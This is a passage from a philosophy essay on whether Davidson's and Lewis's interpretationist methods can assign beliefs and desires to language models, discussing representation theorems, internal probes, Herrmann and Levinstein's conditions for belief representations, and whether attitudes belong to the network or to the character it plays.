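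Savage's theorem yields a single probability function, but it assumes that for each outcome there is an act that would produce it whatever happened. Gaifman and Liu later reduced the number of such acts needed to two. Even so, such an act would have to produce the same outcome whether a meteorite killed everyone or humanity survived for another 200,000 years. If having beliefs required preferences about acts like that, hardly anyone would have beliefs, a problem Hattiangadi and Stefánsson call inapplicability.

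Joyce and Bradley avoid such acts, but the interpreter has no access to what they add. Joyce adds a ranking by confidence, which Karla's preferences do not reveal. Bradley adds sentences with "if". Karla may prefer learning "if there is chicken, there will be white wine" to learning "if there is beef, there will be beer", but no choice between meals would show this. Davidson's interpreter could ask her to compare the sentences, but he has not yet worked out which of her words means "if".

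Of the three problems, inaccessibility is the most serious for a language model. An experimenter can reduce underdetermination by adding sentences with high stakes, and can avoid Savage's impossible acts by using a finite list of possible outcomes. But almost all the evidence that would settle c for a model depends on assuming what its words mean, whether it comes from the model's stated probabilities, its sentences with "if" or a probe trained on its reports. In a note, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson set aside the question of how an interpreter can tell that Karla chose a sentence because she wants it to be true and not because she believes it. An interpreter can also watch what a person does, but with a model that only answers questions, he has to rely on tests of the ranking, which can't show whose preferences it expresses.

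### Whether there is a fact to find

Davidson would reject the assumption that Karla's attitudes are always more definite than the best interpretation. In a 1991 passage that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson quote, he allowed that we may say, if we please, that there is "no fact of the matter" about what someone's words mean. Lewis accepted some indeterminacy, as in the confused desires of a compulsive thief, but less than Davidson did. If interpretations differed more than the person's own unsettled attitudes could explain, he concluded that we had not yet found all the constraints on interpretation.

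With people, the case against Davidson is strong, because Karla can usually tell us which of two events she thinks more likely. We cannot assume in advance that a model has a definite answer. If its reports, behaviour and internal states implied different values of c, it might have no exact credence in the trial's success. But if they agreed, it would be odd to call its credence indeterminate merely because the preference ranking did not determine it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the more radical possibility that our concepts of belief and desire do not determine whether they apply to language models, in which case it might be better to revise the concepts.

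Lewis's principle of charity might narrow the range. Under this principle, the interpreter assigns beliefs that a reasonable person could have reached from the speaker's lifetime of evidence. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter can't know how Karla interprets her evidence, or what she believed before she had any. Developers can keep a record of everything they trained a model on, which is a more complete record than anyone has of a person's evidence. But nobody can calculate from so much text what probability a reasonable reader would assign to the success of one drug trial.

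Assuming that a subject is rational also doesn't rule out some very strange interpretations. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention an objection by Robert Williams, who describes "bubble interpretations" on which a person gives very low credence to events outside her immediate surroundings and is indifferent to them. Such an interpretation of Karla is absurd. The corresponding interpretation of a language model is that it cares only about the reply it is producing and has no attitude to the trial itself. This is harder to dismiss, because developers train models by rewarding replies.

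### Lewis's theory without the theorem

In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott argues that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's objections do not apply to Lewis's theory, because it never depended on a representation theorem. Bolker's theorem places stronger conditions on a ranking than Jeffrey's theory does. Lewis had no reason to require the preferences of Karl, the man in his example, to meet these conditions, and did not suppose that Karl's preferences alone determine his beliefs and desires.

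On Elliott's account, Lewis identified beliefs and desires with inner physical states, and picked out those states by the roles that everyday psychology gives them. They are typically caused by what people perceive, they typically affect what people do, and they mostly make sense together. They need not be ideally rational, since everyone knows that people make mistakes. What a person would do in other circumstances also matters. Karl might fear clowns because he is in a state that would make him run from one, even if he never meets one.

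Elliott also questions inferring preferences from choices. How someone would choose between two options depends on what she would believe if those were her only options, which may differ from what she believes now. A forced choice puts a language model in that situation. Similarly, Yamin and colleagues found that showing a model its own probability changed the costs that best explained its decisions.

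Lewis judged the role of a state by what it normally does in creatures of the same kind. This let him say that a completely paralysed person feels pain, because she is in a state that normally makes people cry out or pull away. On this view, the Zen monk could also have beliefs, provided his inner states are of a sort that normally guide people's choices.

This defence does not work for Davidson, because he did use Jeffrey's theory to get from preferences to degrees of belief. Lewis's approach has a clear advantage when applied to a language model, because an experimenter can find out what the model would do given different evidence by starting a new conversation for each case, which nobody can do with a person. But it is also unclear what a model's kind is, which is a new problem. It might be all copies of one network, all chat models, or everything with the same general design. A state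 that guides choices in one group might do nothing in another, and everyday psychology, which people developed for dealing with one another, doesn't help us choose between them.

### Conditions for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also recommend looking inside the model. They point out that the usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs rely on her wanting something. An economist can offer her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, and see which she takes. He can also pay her by the Brier score, under which she expects to earn most by reporting her real credence. If she reports a probability x for rain, she might receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² if it does not. Someone whose credence is 0.7 expects to receive 79 cents if she reports 0.7 and 75 cents if she reports 0.9.

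A language model can't collect the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein add that it isn't clear whether models have preferences, that their behaviour is limited, and that they share no evolutionary or cultural history with us. They think full access to a model's workings, which Chalmers also stressed, makes up for this. The point about limited behaviour is now out of date, as the coding agents in Levinstein's later paper with Goldstein show, but the problem with payment remains.

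They propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

- **Accuracy.** The representation should mostly mark true sentences as true on subjects where we expect the model to be right, since true beliefs are supposed to explain its success. Like Davidson's charity, this applies first to plain matters of fact.
- **Coherence.** It should roughly obey logic or the laws of probability, give the same result when one rewords a sentence, and extend to sentences with "and" and "not".
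- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it should work for cities, numbers and job candidates.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it in deciding what to write, so that reversing it makes the model's work worse.

No single condition is enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false statements with over 80 per cent accuracy on common facts, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated statements. Coherence is also too easy to satisfy, because a probe might detect what most Westerners believe, which is nearly as coherent as the truth. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, since the internal direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positive and negated statements.

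These conditions fit well with Davidson's method. If changing an internal credence moved the "or" sentences in the ranking as Jeffrey's axiom predicts, the credence would meet the condition of use. But the conditions concern only belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might have beliefs without desires, which Stalnaker's definition rules out. If Herrmann and Levinstein are right, a model could have beliefs about the drug trial while its preference ranking expressed no desire.

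### The model or the character

Even a successful interpretation doesn't settle whose attitudes it describes. The network behind a chat model can continue almost any text, and the helpful assistant is only one of the characters it can write. Goldstein and Levinstein tend to think that questions about representation mainly concern the language model, while questions about action concern the chatbot built from it. Davidson's method can't separate these questions so cleanly, because each preference depends on both beliefs and desires.

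The assistant might be like a part in a play. An actor playing Macbeth says that he wants the crown, but we know that he doesn't want it himself because he behaves differently offstage. We can't make the same comparison for a network, since everything it writes continues some text. To attribute a desire to the network itself, such as the desire to please the user, an interpreter would need to show that this desire explains the choices of many different characters.

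Gilg and colleagues' utility probe suggests that desires belong to the character the model plays, because the probe's scores for harmful and harmless replies swapped when Gemma played an evil character. So the internal state that helps cause the choices seems to depend on which character the model is playing.

Two characters played by the same network may have opposite desires but the same beliefs. Suppose the assistant wants the drug trial to succeed, while a villain wants it to fail and ranks the seven sentences in the reverse order. The same probabilities then fit both rankings, with the sign of every desirability reversed for the villain. For the villain, success has a desirability of −6 and its negation 2, so the formula gives (0 − 2)/(−6 − 2) = 0.25, as it did for the assistant. An experimenter can compare the two characters' beliefs without settling c, because the ratio between the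 probabilities of delay and failure is the same for every permitted value of c. If that ratio were two thirds for the assistant and three halves for the villain, they would differ in their beliefs as well as their desires.

If such ratios matched across many subjects and characters, an interpretationist who accepts Stalnaker's definition could say that each character has its own beliefs, and that the characters agree because the same network produces them. She couldn't say, as would otherwise be natural, that the beliefs belong to the network and the desires to the characters, because on Stalnaker's definition whatever has the beliefs must also have the desires.
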